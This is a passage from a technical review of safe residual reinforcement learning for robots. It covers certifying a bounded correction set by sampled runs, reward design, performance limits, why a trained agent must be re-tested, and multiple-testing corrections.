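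One can also search over all sizes at once instead of testing increasing sizes one by one. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) draws a batch of random disturbance sequences and looks for the largest factor by which all of them can be scaled without causing a violation, while also adjusting the controller's parameters. The bound is looser because the same samples determine both the design and its guarantee. For a simulated car following another car, 500 sequences gave a violation bound of 4.6% at 99% confidence. If the controller and the disturbance size had been fixed beforehand, 500 runs without a violation would have given a bound of 0.9%.

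### The shape of the set

Krasowski and colleagues use an interval for each input, so E is a box. A box is easy to sample from, but it allows the largest change in speed to coincide with the largest change in turning rate, which may be the most dangerous combination. They mention *zonotopes* as an alternative, which are shapes built by adding line segments together and can have slanted sides.

In the wheeled robot, for example, the forward speed is the average of the two wheel speeds, and the turning rate is their difference divided by the distance between the wheels. Suppose the wheels are 10 centimetres apart and each wheel's speed may change by up to 0.01 m/s. The forward speed can then change by up to 0.01 m/s and the turning rate by up to 0.2 rad/s, but they can't both change by the full amount at once. The allowed combinations form a diamond, which is a zonotope with half the area of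 the box around it. At a corner of that box, one wheel would have to change by 0.02 m/s, twice its limit.

Limits can also differ between inputs for physical reasons. *SwingRL* (2026), which trains a controller for loads hanging from a cable, keeps the vertical correction smaller than the normal lowering speed, so the correction can slow a load descending at that speed but cannot pull it back up. Other work on learned corrections, or *residuals*, often treats their size as a tuning parameter. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) multiplies the correction by a small factor, chosen for each task without a safety test, to prevent large deviations from the base policy.

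In the procedure of Krasowski and colleagues, E has the same size and shape in every state, and only its centre moves with the base controller's output. The state that tolerates the smallest corrections therefore limits corrections everywhere. If a robot could tolerate changes of 0.1 m/s in an open hall but only 0.01 m/s in a narrow doorway it also has to pass through, the lower limit would apply in the hall as well. In the published experiment, the rule about driving straight restricted turning corrections throughout the run, although it matters only while the robot evades an obstacle.

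This holds only if the test runs visit the delicate state often enough. If they rarely go through the doorway, the algorithm may accept a set that is far too large for that state.

Several methods vary the limit on the correction. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) calculates a new limit at every step for a robot arm following a planned motion. When the arm is far from its planned position, the base controller pulls it back strongly, which allows a larger learned correction. A constant limit would have to be small enough for the worst case, which occurs close to the planned position. If the agent proposes too large a correction, the method shortens it but keeps its direction. The calculation requires a bound on how quickly the base controller reduces the error, so it doesn't work for a black-box controller.

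Other methods vary the corrections mainly to make learning more efficient. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) permits them only where the base policy is uncertain. *Residual Robot Learning for Object-Centric Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2022) describes earlier systems that switched corrections on only near the goal, or only after the base controller had run for 3.9 seconds. Concentrating the corrections near the goal can help a robot learn to insert a part, but mistakes there may do the most damage.

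The sampling theorem does not require E to be constant. The disturbance generator could draw from a set E(x) that depends on the current state, and the N runs would still be independent. The ladder would then enlarge E(x) by the same factor in every state. However, the user would have to know beforehand which states are delicate, and a user who can only run the controller may not know this.

### Where the base controller comes from

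The procedure cannot start without a base controller that passes the first check. In her dissertation, Krasowski calls this "a critical pre-condition". The base controller has to satisfy only the safety specification, so it may be slow.

If engineers have a model of the system, they can construct a controller directly from a temporal logic specification. Ait Si and colleagues do this for a simulated robot that must be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6, without leaving its arena. Because the system is linear, they can formulate an exact optimisation problem for the controller and the largest disturbance it tolerates. That disturbance is 0.0686 units per coordinate at each step, in an arena 2.7 units wide. In this example, disturbing the position has the same effect as disturbing the input, so the result gives the size of a possible E. The guarantee covers every sequence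 of disturbances up to that size, but only from one starting position. A sampled-run check from that position is useful only if the real machine differs from the model.

Another option is to imitate an expert. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) trains a base policy to copy recorded demonstrations, freezes it, and then learns corrections that help it complete the task. An imitated controller may behave badly in states that the expert never visited. Random disturbances push the robot into some of those states, so the disturbed check is a good test here. Imitation can also produce a policy that chooses its inputs partly at random. The sampled-run check allows this because it already covers other things that vary randomly between runs.

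Engineers can also write the controller by hand. In the experiment by Krasowski and colleagues, one program set waypoints that either followed the best path or avoided the obstacle, and another steered the robot towards them. They describe this as relatively easy, but the case was simple, with a single obstacle that did not react to the robot.

The procedure cannot begin without a safe controller, and finding one may be the hard part of the problem. Krasowski and colleagues argue that safety alone can be much easier to achieve than safety and performance together. They give the example of motorway driving, where a safe controller often exists but one that also performs well is very hard to design. This is plausible, since a car that keeps a long distance and rarely changes lanes avoids many dangers, but they did not test it and left motorway driving for future work.

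The requirement also means that the base controller needs a safety margin large enough to absorb corrections worth learning. A controller that is safe only when it executes every command exactly leaves no room for E.

*Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) points out that a weak base policy can severely limit what learned corrections achieve, and a small E makes that limit strict. If the base controller takes a 2-metre detour, speed corrections that gain 2 centimetres will not make up for it. In practice, the base controller has to be reasonably efficient as well as safe, so part of the advantage of designing it for safety alone is lost.

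## Learning a residual inside the allowed set

In the second stage, an agent takes over from the random number generator. It observes the situation and chooses a correction e from E, and the machine receives the base controller's input plus that correction. The inputs available in state x are therefore

A(x) = u(x) ⊕ E = { u(x) + e : e in E }

where ⊕, the *Minkowski sum*, shifts E so that it surrounds the base controller's output. In the earlier example, where the base controller outputs 0.200 m/s and 0.500 rad/s, the agent can choose any speed from 0.18 to 0.22 m/s and any turning rate from 0.47 to 0.53 rad/s.

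Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions can learn the correction, because an engineer can treat the base controller as part of the environment. The algorithm chooses an action e from E, and the environment adds u(x), moves the machine and returns a new state and a reward. Krasowski and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common general-purpose algorithm, from a public software library.

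Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow an action. If the base controller chooses its inputs partly at random, a critic that receives only the state and the correction cannot determine which input the machine received. Dodeja and colleagues, in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore give the critic the sum of the base controller's input and the correction, instead of the correction alone. On a simulated lifting task, either kind of critic worked with a deterministic base controller, but only the critic that received the sum worked with a randomised one.

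### Confining the network's output

A neural network can output any number, so something has to keep its corrections inside E. The usual method is to squash and scale. If z is the network's raw output for one input and b is the limit on that input, the correction is

e = b · tanh(z)

which always lies between −b and b. Training adjusts the network by following gradients, and the slope of this function is b·(1 − tanh²(z)). At z = 2 the slope is 7% of its value at the centre, and at z = 3 it is 1%. An agent that reaches the edge of E early in training may therefore be slow to leave it.

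In *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control*, Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji (2026) use this method on a simulated leg-rehabilitation robot. They limit the corrections at its three joints to 5, 3 and 2 newton metres. They trained five agents from different random seeds. After 80 training runs, four tracked the reference path with an error of 11 to 13 millimetres. The fifth had an error of 25 millimetres, and at least one of its corrections was almost at its limit 99.8% of the time.

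Clipping is simpler, since any output beyond b just becomes b. The gradient passes through unchanged inside the limits and is zero outside them, so an algorithm that differentiates through the action gets no signal to bring an output back inside. PPO does not have this problem in the same form, because it samples actions and makes the successful ones more likely, and the clipping can be treated as part of the environment. But all samples beyond a given limit produce the same result, so the outcomes don't show how far beyond it they were. Clipping also changes how the agent explores. If the random exploration has a standard deviation equal to b, about 32% of the samples for each input land exactly on a limit, which almost never happens with the uniform disturbances of the first check.

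For sets of other shapes, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) describes several forms of *action masking*. They require a convex set with a centre and boundary that one can compute. The ray mask moves each proposed action along a straight line towards the centre until it fits. This mapping does not depend on the network's weights, so the gradient of an action's log-probability stays as it was. The distributional mask instead sets the probability density π to zero outside the set and rescales the rest. If Z is the probability that the original policy assigned to E, the new density is π/Z, and the gradient gains a second term:

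∇ log(π/Z) = ∇ log π − ∇ log Z

Z is easy to calculate for a box and independent normal distributions, but other shapes may require numerical integration. For the two-wheeled robot's diamond-shaped set, it is easier to have the network propose a change to each wheel's speed, within that wheel's interval, and then use a linear formula to convert the two changes into a forward speed and a turning rate.

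### A reward relative to the base controller

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, the reward compares each step with the step that the base controller would have taken:

r(t) = κ · ( d_base(t+1) − d(t+1) )

Here d(t+1) is the robot's distance to the goal after the corrected input, and d_base(t+1) is the distance it would have had from the same state with the base controller's input alone. An agent that never makes a correction scores exactly zero. With steps of a thirtieth of a second, a speed correction of 0.002 m/s brings the robot at most 0.07 millimetres closer per step, so the constant κ has to be large. Krasowski and colleagues set it so that the total reward for a run lies roughly between −5 and 5.

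The comparison removes differences between runs that have nothing to do with the agent. One run may start close to the goal with a clear path, and another far away behind an obstacle. If the reward only measured progress, these differences could easily hide the effect of corrections worth 2 centimetres. The comparison also requires computing the step not taken. A simulator can do this from any state, but a real robot cannot make both moves from the same state.

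This reward also has a weakness, because it rewards speed corrections but almost ignores turning, even when a small turn would put the robot on a shorter path. Within one step, a turning correction of 0.01 rad/s changes the position of a robot driving at 0.2 m/s by only about a thousandth of a millimetre. The benefit comes later, but each later comparison starts from the state that the robot has actually reached, so the base controller gets the same improved heading and the advantage cancels out. Comparing the whole run with a run of the base controller from the same start would credit both kinds of correction.

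Neither version contains a term for safety. Krasowski and colleagues argue that the agent doesn't need one, because the disturbed base controller has already passed the check on E and corrections from the same set will most likely be safe too. Without a safety term, there is no penalty coefficient to tune, and the agent needs to observe only what matters for performance. In their experiment, it observes the goal, the best path, its heading error and the relative position of the obstacle, but not the obstacle's speed or heading, although the evasion rule depends on both.

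An agent without a safety term in its reward gains nothing by preserving the base controller's margin and will use it up wherever that brings more reward. The leg-rehabilitation robot's reward, for example, covers tracking errors and the size and smoothness of the corrections, but not the joint limits. On a circular path that was not part of the training, the learned corrections reduced the average error from 21.7 to 12.1 millimetres, but recorded joint-limit violations rose from 44 to 101. Part of this path runs along the limit of one joint, so better tracking brings the robot closer to that limit. Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji also compared 23 stored policies from earlier training. One had an average error of 12.2 millimetres and 1,031 violations, while another had an average error of 12.7 millimetres and no violations, so choosing between them by tracking error alone would have favoured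 the less safe policy.

*Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (Mostafa, El-Fakharany and Khaled, 2026) describes a similar problem with a simulated robot that catches heavy drill pipes swinging from a hoist. The agent could shift the gripper's target by up to 2 centimetres and change when the clamps closed. The first trained agent reduced the speed at first contact by 18%, but it closed the clamps early, so they landed with 22% more force. Mostafa and colleagues then smoothed the corrections, extended the training runs past capture and added a penalty for the highest force in the run. The new agent's median peak force was 22% below the base controller's.

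Nobody had certified the set of corrections beforehand in either case, so these are not failures of the two-stage procedure. Both cases still show that limiting the corrections offers little protection by itself. If the reward omits safety, safety depends entirely on whether the first check left enough margin for the agent's optimised corrections.

### Does a residual learn faster?

Training starts from behaviour that already works, the agent has a much smaller range of actions to explore, and few runs should end in a crash. Learning a correction to an existing controller became known as *residual reinforcement learning* in 2018, when Johannink, Bahl and colleagues published *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*. They tried it on a robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-written controller moved the arm, and the agent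 learned to deal with contact and friction.

With the standing blocks aligned, the hand-written controller and the combination both succeeded in all 20 trials. With the blocks rotated by up to 20 degrees, the controller alone succeeded twice and the combination 15 times. Training took about 8,000 samples, or three hours on the real robot. The same algorithm without the controller learned more slowly and performed worse in the end, in simulation and on the real arm. It also visited a wider range of states, which Johannink and colleagues note could be dangerous on hardware.

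It is hard to tell how much of such a gain comes from the base controller, because later studies usually change several things at once. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) reports a 200-fold reduction in steps on a simulated box-clearing task, from 40 million to 200,000. However, both methods in this comparison learn a residual. They differ in that the slower one uses PPO, which discards its data after each update, while the faster one reuses old data.

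A fairer test of the base policy, in the same paper, compares the residual method with an algorithm that has all the other improvements but no base policy or residual. On an easy task, picking up and placing a can, the residual method reached a high success rate after about 75,000 steps and the alternatives after about 150,000. On a harder task, placing a square nut on a peg, the residual method and the algorithm without a base policy both passed 90% within 150,000 steps. On these tasks, the choice of algorithm apparently mattered far more than the base policy.

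Starting from competent behaviour helps if the agent preserves it. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains a real robot to insert pegs with some human help, initially sets all corrections to zero, so the robot begins by doing exactly what its base policy does. Without this zero start, training on an easy peg took 16 minutes instead of 8, although the final success rate was 100% either way.

Even then, performance may drop before it improves. Dodeja and colleagues trained plain residual agents on the can task with camera images as input, and the success rate fell to 0% early in training before recovering. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* traces this kind of collapse to the critic, whose initially random estimates lead the agent away from behaviour that was already good. Without data from the base policy, the agent failed completely at peg insertion, the hardest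 task in the study. Recording 20,000 steps of the base policy before training prevented this. Training the critic separately beforehand did not help and often slowed learning.

A certified E limits the damage from such a collapse because the agent still cannot leave the set. This is an advantage over methods that choose the limit by trial and error. Many training runs may still fail, because the check covers uniform disturbances and a half-trained agent may push in one direction for a whole run. With uncertified limits, most runs can fail even when the residual is bounded. When Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji continued training their agent on four different paths, 70 of the 80 runs ended early.

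The smaller range of actions can also make learning harder. In many residual methods the correction is about a tenth the size of the base action, and the critic receives only their sum, so it has difficulty detecting which corrections raise the reward. Adding layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the corrections. With this change and the recorded data, the method in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* learned about five times as fast as earlier residual methods over six simulated tasks. On the peg insertion it reached 90% success about six times as fast as Policy Decorator, a leading method that also limits the size of its corrections. Such earlier methods could need more than a million steps, although the main attraction of the approach is efficiency.

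Dodeja and colleagues restrict corrections to states where the base policy's uncertainty is above a threshold, which they lower to zero during training. They compared this method with Policy Decorator, a plain residual, a method that fine-tunes the base policy, and one that picks the better of an imitated and a learned action, using five random seeds for each. With one type of base policy, their method did best on all three manipulation tasks, while the plain residual improved on the base policy only in the easiest. With another type, their method did best on two tasks and roughly tied with fine-tuning on the third. When it measured uncertainty by the distance to the training data, it failed to improve on base policies trained on recordings of aimless behavior, because such policies can choose bad actions even where that measure is low. A different measure of uncertainty solved this.

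These experiments make it plausible that a residual learns faster than an agent starting from nothing, perhaps by a factor of two if the algorithms are otherwise equal. They say little about safety. Johannink and colleagues, Dodeja and colleagues and *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* measured success or reward and verified no safety specification, and Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji explicitly claim no safety guarantee. (Stability proofs for bounded residuals exist, but they rest on assumptions about the system.)

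Mostafa and colleagues came closest to a check. Their final system completed 200 random simulated jobs without a failure, and success also required that the pipe touch only the gripper's rollers. The formula for the sampled-run check therefore bounds the failure probability at 1.5% with 95% confidence, provided that they did not use the 200 jobs to choose the controller. The base controller had also completed all 200, so the residual reduced the forces with no visible loss of reliability.

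Krasowski and colleagues verified their learned controller, but they compared its performance only with the base controller's. The agent overtook the base controller after about 50,000 of its one million training steps. Because they did not also compare it with an agent that learned the same task from scratch, or with one that had safety in its reward, this result does not show that separating the two objectives made learning faster.

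### The ceiling on performance

Let J(E) be the highest average return the agent can achieve with corrections from E. If E contains zero, J(E) is at least the return of the base controller, since the agent can always leave the controller's action unchanged. Enlarging E never lowers J(E).

Even the best policy the agent can learn with bounded corrections may perform far worse than another safe controller. Suppose the base controller avoids an obstacle by driving a 4-metre detour at 0.2 m/s, which takes 20 seconds. With speed corrections of up to 0.02 m/s, the agent can cut this to 18.2 seconds. A different controller might wait two seconds for the obstacle to pass and then drive 2 metres straight to the goal, arriving after 12 seconds. This second strategy may be just as safe, but the agent cannot reach it through small corrections to a controller that steers into the detour.

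Feedback further limits what a learned correction can achieve, because the base controller counteracts it like any other disturbance. A robot driving at 0.2 m/s for ten seconds with a constant turning correction of 0.01 rad/s would end up about 10 centimetres to the side if nothing opposed the correction. If the base controller steers back towards its intended heading at 1 rad/s per radian of error, the heading error settles at 0.01 radians and the robot drifts less than 2 centimetres. A base controller with stronger feedback can tolerate a larger E, but each learned correction then achieves less.

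Dodeja and colleagues observed a ceiling of this kind when they kept their uncertainty threshold constant instead of lowering it to zero. The agent could then never act where the base policy was confident, and its performance stayed close to the base policy's. An engineer could try to raise the ceiling by certifying the learned controller, using it as the new base controller and repeating the procedure. Each round needs new test runs, and after three rounds at 95% confidence each, the overall confidence is only about 85%.

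*Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (Yang and Das, 2026) measures how the size of the limit affects performance and failures. In the simulation, a magnetic microrobot pushes a cell along a curved path while a current of up to 10.8 pixels per second carries it off course. A run fails if the cell strays more than 10 pixels from the path. Yang and Das trained one agent for each of three limits and tested each agent 20 times.

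| Limit on the correction (pixels/s) | Average share of path completed | Tracking error in successful runs (pixels) | Time in successful runs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30% | 0.95 | 19.9 |
| 7.5 | 100% | 0.74 | 19.4 |
| 15 | 92% | 0.70 | 21.6 |

With the smallest limit, only 2 of the 20 runs succeeded, because the agent could not counteract a strong current. With the largest limit, 17 succeeded. Yang and Das attribute the three failures to occasional overcorrection and chose the middle limit. The result for the smallest limit is clear, but three failures in 20 runs of a single trained agent could easily be chance. The base controller in this task also often fails on its own, so a larger limit lets the agent prevent more failures as well as cause more. If the base controller were already safe, failures would probably start to increase at a smaller limit.

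Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji retrained their agent with limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the original ones and found average errors of 12.3, 13.2 and 15.4 millimetres. The error rose with the limit, which is consistent with the inequality for J(E). The inequality concerns the best possible agent, and training in a larger set may find a worse one. The differences may also be due to chance, because each result comes from a single training run, and in another of their experiments the error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 millimetres.

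They also tried scaling down the output of an already trained agent, which avoids this variation. At full strength, its error was 7.2 millimetres and the joints stayed at least 6.3 degrees from their limits. At half strength, the error rose to 7.7 millimetres and the clearance to 7.3 degrees. The base controller's error on a similar test was about 25 millimetres, so halving the corrections kept most of the improvement.

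Neither study certified a violation probability at any of its limits, so the trade-off between certified safety and performance remains unmeasured. An engineer can at least check how often the trained agent reaches the edge of E. In the main test of the rehabilitation robot, only one of the three corrections came within 5% of its limit, for 0.2% of the time, so a larger set would probably have improved performance little. The agent of Krasowski and colleagues ended up choosing mostly corrections near the edge. Its reward grew in proportion to the speed correction, which encourages such choices whatever the size of the set, but also means that the small E limited the agent.

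## Why the learned controller must be checked again

The first check drew a new random correction from E at every step. Random corrections push in different directions, so they largely cancel. A trained agent may mostly choose corrections near the edge of E, and may push the same way at every step. E can therefore be safe for almost every random sequence of corrections but unsafe for the sequence that an agent learns.

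### Random corrections cancel, learned ones add up

Suppose a robot's sideways position p starts at zero, and every step adds a correction between −e and e:

p(t+1) = p(t) + ξ(t)

A run lasts 300 steps, and the specification requires p to stay within 50e of zero. The base controller does nothing to bring the robot back.

If the corrections are uniformly random, each has a variance of e²/3. The variances of independent corrections add up, so after 300 steps their sum has a variance of 100e² and a standard deviation of 10e. The limit is five standard deviations away, and about one run in a million crosses it, at the end or on the way. A 59-run check will almost certainly pass, and so will a 3,000-run check. Passing is the correct result, because random corrections are safe here.

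An agent that always chooses +e reaches the limit at step 50 and crosses it at step 51 in every run. At 30 steps per second, that is 1.7 seconds into a ten-second run. A much smaller bias is also dangerous. If the corrections still vary randomly but average e/6 instead of zero, the expected position after 300 steps is at the limit, and more than half of the runs will cross it.

In the published experiment, with a limit of 0.002 m/s and no feedback, random speed corrections would typically move the robot about 0.7 millimetres along its path in ten seconds. A constant correction would move it 2 centimetres, about thirty times as far. That distance is probably harmless there, but the first check did not test shifts of that size.

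An engineer can make the first check more informative by drawing one correction per run and holding it constant. The sampling theorem permits this because it allows any distribution over sequences of corrections. In the example, any constant correction larger than e/6 breaks the limit, so five runs out of six fail and the check would reject E almost at once. But it may also reject sets in which the trained agent would have been safe.

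### How feedback narrows the gap

Now suppose the base controller removes a tenth of the deviation at every step:

p(t+1) = 0.9·p(t) + ξ(t)

If the agent always pushes by e, the deviation p grows until the controller removes as much per step as the agent adds. This happens when 0.1·p = e, so no sequence of corrections from E can take the robot beyond 10e. The robot therefore now stays within the original limit of 50e even with the agent's corrections. If the corrections are random, the standard deviation s settles where s² = 0.81·s² + e²/3, at about 1.3e.

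The table shows how the gap depends on the fraction of the deviation that remains after each step.

| Fraction remaining | Largest possible deviation in 300 steps | Standard deviation with random corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 300e | 10e | 30 |
| 0.99 | 95e | 4.1e | 23 |
| 0.9 | 10e | 1.3e | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2e | 0.67e | 3 |

If 0.9 of a correction's effect remains after each step, the effect halves in less than seven steps, so only the most recent corrections matter. A random generator is far more likely to produce corrections in the same direction for a dozen steps in a row than for 300.

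If the limit were 7e, a constant push would still cross it at step 12, even though random corrections would cross it in fewer than one run in a million.

A similar pattern holds for nonlinear systems. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, use a factor L that limits how much the distance between two trajectories can grow in one step. In their bound, the likely deviation under random disturbances after t steps is proportional to

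√( (L^(2t) − 1) / (L² − 1) )

Adding up the largest possible pushes instead gives a deviation proportional to (L^t − 1)/(L − 1). For L = 1, the two expressions become √t and t. The paper points out that worst-case analysis can be too conservative, because random disturbances rarely produce the worst case. This is a good argument for gusts of wind, but training can make an agent produce the same push at every step.

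The first check is therefore a better guide to the agent's safety when the base controller is strongly stabilising. But the user of a black-box controller may not know how strong its feedback is.

### Why the tested probability does not carry over

There is a general bound on how much more often an agent can fail than random corrections do. Suppose that the agent chooses its corrections partly at random and that, in every state, its probability density is at most c times the uniform density on E. The densities of successive corrections multiply. The starting states, the physics and the obstacle's responses follow the same rules in both cases. Over K steps, any given run is therefore at most c^K times as likely with the agent as in the test. Adding up all the runs that violate the specification gives

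P_agent(violation) ≤ c^K · P_test(violation)

For c = 1.1 and K = 300, the factor c^K is about 2.6 trillion. Even a tested violation probability of one in a million then gives no useful bound on the agent's violation probability. To keep the factor at 2, c could be at most 1.0023, which would leave the agent almost no freedom to prefer one correction to another.

An agent with c = 1.1 is still close to random. For example, it could avoid the lowest 9% of the interval from −e to e and draw corrections uniformly from the rest. In the example without feedback, this agent drifts by 27e on average and crosses the limit in roughly 0.8% of runs, which is several thousand times as often as with uniform corrections but far less often than the bound allows.

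For some specifications, however, the bound is exact. Suppose a run counts as a violation if none of its 300 corrections falls in the lowest 9% of the interval. This agent violates the specification on every run, while corrections drawn uniformly from the interval violate it on average once in 2.6 trillion runs. So no smaller bound holds in general without further assumptions about the system or the specification.

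Krasowski and colleagues verify a deterministic agent, which always chooses the same correction in a given state. A uniform generator picks exactly that correction with probability zero, so no finite c exists. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) explains that the density ratio generally does not exist for such policies when actions are continuous. A lemma in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) implies that replacing the uniform disturbances with normally distributed ones does not help. A slightly random policy can approximate the deterministic one, but if it spreads each of two inputs over a tenth of its interval, c is 100 and the factor c^300 is still 10^600.

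*Importance sampling* could instead reuse the runs from the first check by giving more weight to those the agent would be likely to produce. A run's weight is the product of the density ratios at all its steps, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the variance of this product may grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". For the agent that avoids the lowest 9% of corrections, every run containing such a correction gets a weight of zero, which leaves one usable run in 2.6 trillion.

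Reweighting can work if the method also restricts the agent. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much more likely the new policy may be to take any action than a known safe policy. The limit starts strict and is relaxed until the risk estimated from the safe policy's reweighted data reaches the user's tolerance. The method was tested on an artificial version of a molecular design problem, in which a language model proposes sequences, some of them infeasible. Without the limit, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%, whereas the limit let the user control that share directly.

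In that experiment, each proposal is a single action. A robot makes hundreds of corrections per run, so the permitted ratios would multiply. The method also requires each policy to give some probability to every action that the others might take, which rules out deterministic agents. As in standard conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data.

### What the final check adds

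The third step avoids all these difficulties by testing the trained agent directly. The engineer freezes the agent, runs it together with the base controller N times, and applies the same theorem as before. This takes no more runs than before, because the theorem does not depend on how the controller was produced. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, only the starting state varies between runs.

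The engineer has to test the version of the agent that will be deployed. PPO trains a policy that chooses its actions partly at random. Removing the randomness after training produces a different controller, so a test of the random version would not certify the deterministic one.

The final check provides the entire guarantee for the learned controller. Its bound would hold with the same confidence even if the first check had passed by luck or been skipped, so the engineer does not need to multiply the two confidence levels. The first check is useful in practice because it helps the engineer choose E and makes a pass at the end more likely. How much more likely depends on the system, and the procedure comes with no theorem about it.

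Testing the agent directly also shows how others react to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car accelerates aggressively, the pedestrian may decide not to cross, so data about pedestrians in front of a slow car no longer apply. A learned speed increase could provoke that reaction even if small random changes in speed never did.

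Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues transfer the guarantee to an updated policy by adding a safety margin based on a constant, β, times the largest change in any input. In the two examples above, the corresponding constants are 300 without feedback and 10 with it. Calculating β requires known limits on how strongly the car and the pedestrian respond to changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise treats a threshold as valid only for the policy that generated its data, and adds an offset for the next policy. New test runs make such assumptions unnecessary, but they must use a controller whose safety is still unknown.

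The procedure gives no formal guarantee for exploration during training, because the agent changes with every update and neither check applies to it. Even an untrained agent can be more dangerous than uniform disturbances. If it explores with normally distributed noise of standard deviation e, clipped to E, about one run in 10,000 crosses the limit in the example without feedback, roughly 100 times as many as with uniform noise.

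Krasowski and colleagues trained their agent for a million steps, with at most 300 steps per run, or at least 3,300 runs. If 5% of these had violated the specification, there would have been more than 160 violations. Violations do no damage in a simulator, but anyone who trains on a real machine needs another safeguard.

### Choosing among several agents

Training results depend on the random seed, so engineers often train several agents and keep the best one. Suppose they train five, test each with N = 50 and ε = 0.05, and choose the fastest of those that pass. Each test has up to a 7.7% chance of passing an agent whose violation probability is above 5%. Over five tests, these chances add up to as much as 38.5%, so the confidence in the chosen agent falls from 92.3% to 61.5%.

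This sum, known as the *union bound*, is valid even if the tests share the same starting states. If the five sets of runs are independent, the confidence is slightly higher, at 67.0%. Prinster and colleagues describe the underlying bias, which is that picking the most aggressively optimised candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk was underestimated.

Testing each of the five agents with 82 runs, 410 in total, restores the original confidence, since 5 · 0.95^82 is about 7.5%. It usually takes fewer runs to choose one agent using separate runs and then test only that agent with 50 new ones. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents from five random seeds and report a final check of one learned agent. The 92.3% confidence applies if they chose that agent without looking at its test runs.

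Testing several agents can still be worthwhile. *CSPI-MT* (2024), a method for improving decision rules that depend on a cutoff, corrects for multiple tests in this way. In one of its examples, the most promising cutoff fails the safety test, but testing several cutoffs with the correction finds at least one that passes.

Suppose the robot's five agents each have a true violation probability of 1%. One agent has a 61% chance of passing a 50-run test. If all five take 82-run tests, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. The engineer could instead use all 410 runs on one agent and decide beforehand to allow up to 13 violations. That agent would almost certainly pass, and the test would have a confidence of about 95%. Spreading the runs over several agents makes more sense if some of them may be unsafe.

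The correction is also necessary if the engineer tests the fastest agent first and moves on to the next only after a failure.

### After a failed check

An agent that violates the specification in 1% of runs still fails a 59-run test 45% of the time, so the engineer should plan for further attempts without lowering the confidence level.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a way to do this for a system that is trained and tested indefinitely. The user sets a total error budget and gives each successive test a smaller share of it. In the simplest form, the first test gets 1/2 of the budget, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and so on, and these fractions add up to one. With a total budget of 5% and ε = 0.05, the first test requires 72 runs without a violation, the second 94, the third 107 and the hundredth 239. If every test had its own 5% error level,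 the union bound would give no guarantee after 20 tests. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) divides its error level in a similar way, with fractions that shrink more slowly.

The simplest remedy is to shrink the set E. In the example without feedback, an agent that always pushes one way becomes safe if E shrinks to a sixth of its size. The engineer can retrain the agent with the smaller set or scale down the existing agent's corrections.

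The engineer can also use scaling to plan the final check from the start. The engineer tests the agent at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its strength, in that order, and keeps the last version that passes before the first failure. As in the search for E, the confidence is the same as for one test.

Another option is to retrain with more emphasis on safety. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) computed STL robustness values from runs of two learned controllers, one for a racing game and one for a small wheeled robot, then used the results to adjust the rewards and retrain both controllers. The share of runs that met the specification rose for all six rules, by 8 to 91 percentage points. The paper reports an average increase of 43.8 points, but the average calculated from the rates in its tables is 39.5.

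After retraining, the worst violation was less severe for only three of the six rules. In the racing game, the share of runs that obeyed the rule to stay on the track rose from 8% to 99%, but the one remaining violation was as severe as the worst before retraining. Retraining also puts safety back into the reward, which the two-stage design was meant to avoid.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that retraining may cause new failures because it changes the controller everywhere. Blocking the last action before a crash is often not enough either, since a car may already be going too fast to stop. Their method, ReachECO, calculates all the states the controller might reach. If these include an unsafe state, it looks for a different action, and if no action helps, it goes back one step and tries again. It then changes only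 the affected parts of the controller and repeats the verification from the earliest step the change could influence.

On a simulated cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers. Given only the definition of a collision, it changed 12.6% of the controller's behaviour and took 19 seconds on average. Fine-tuning with a method that uses STL changed 41.4%, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test run. ReachECO also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

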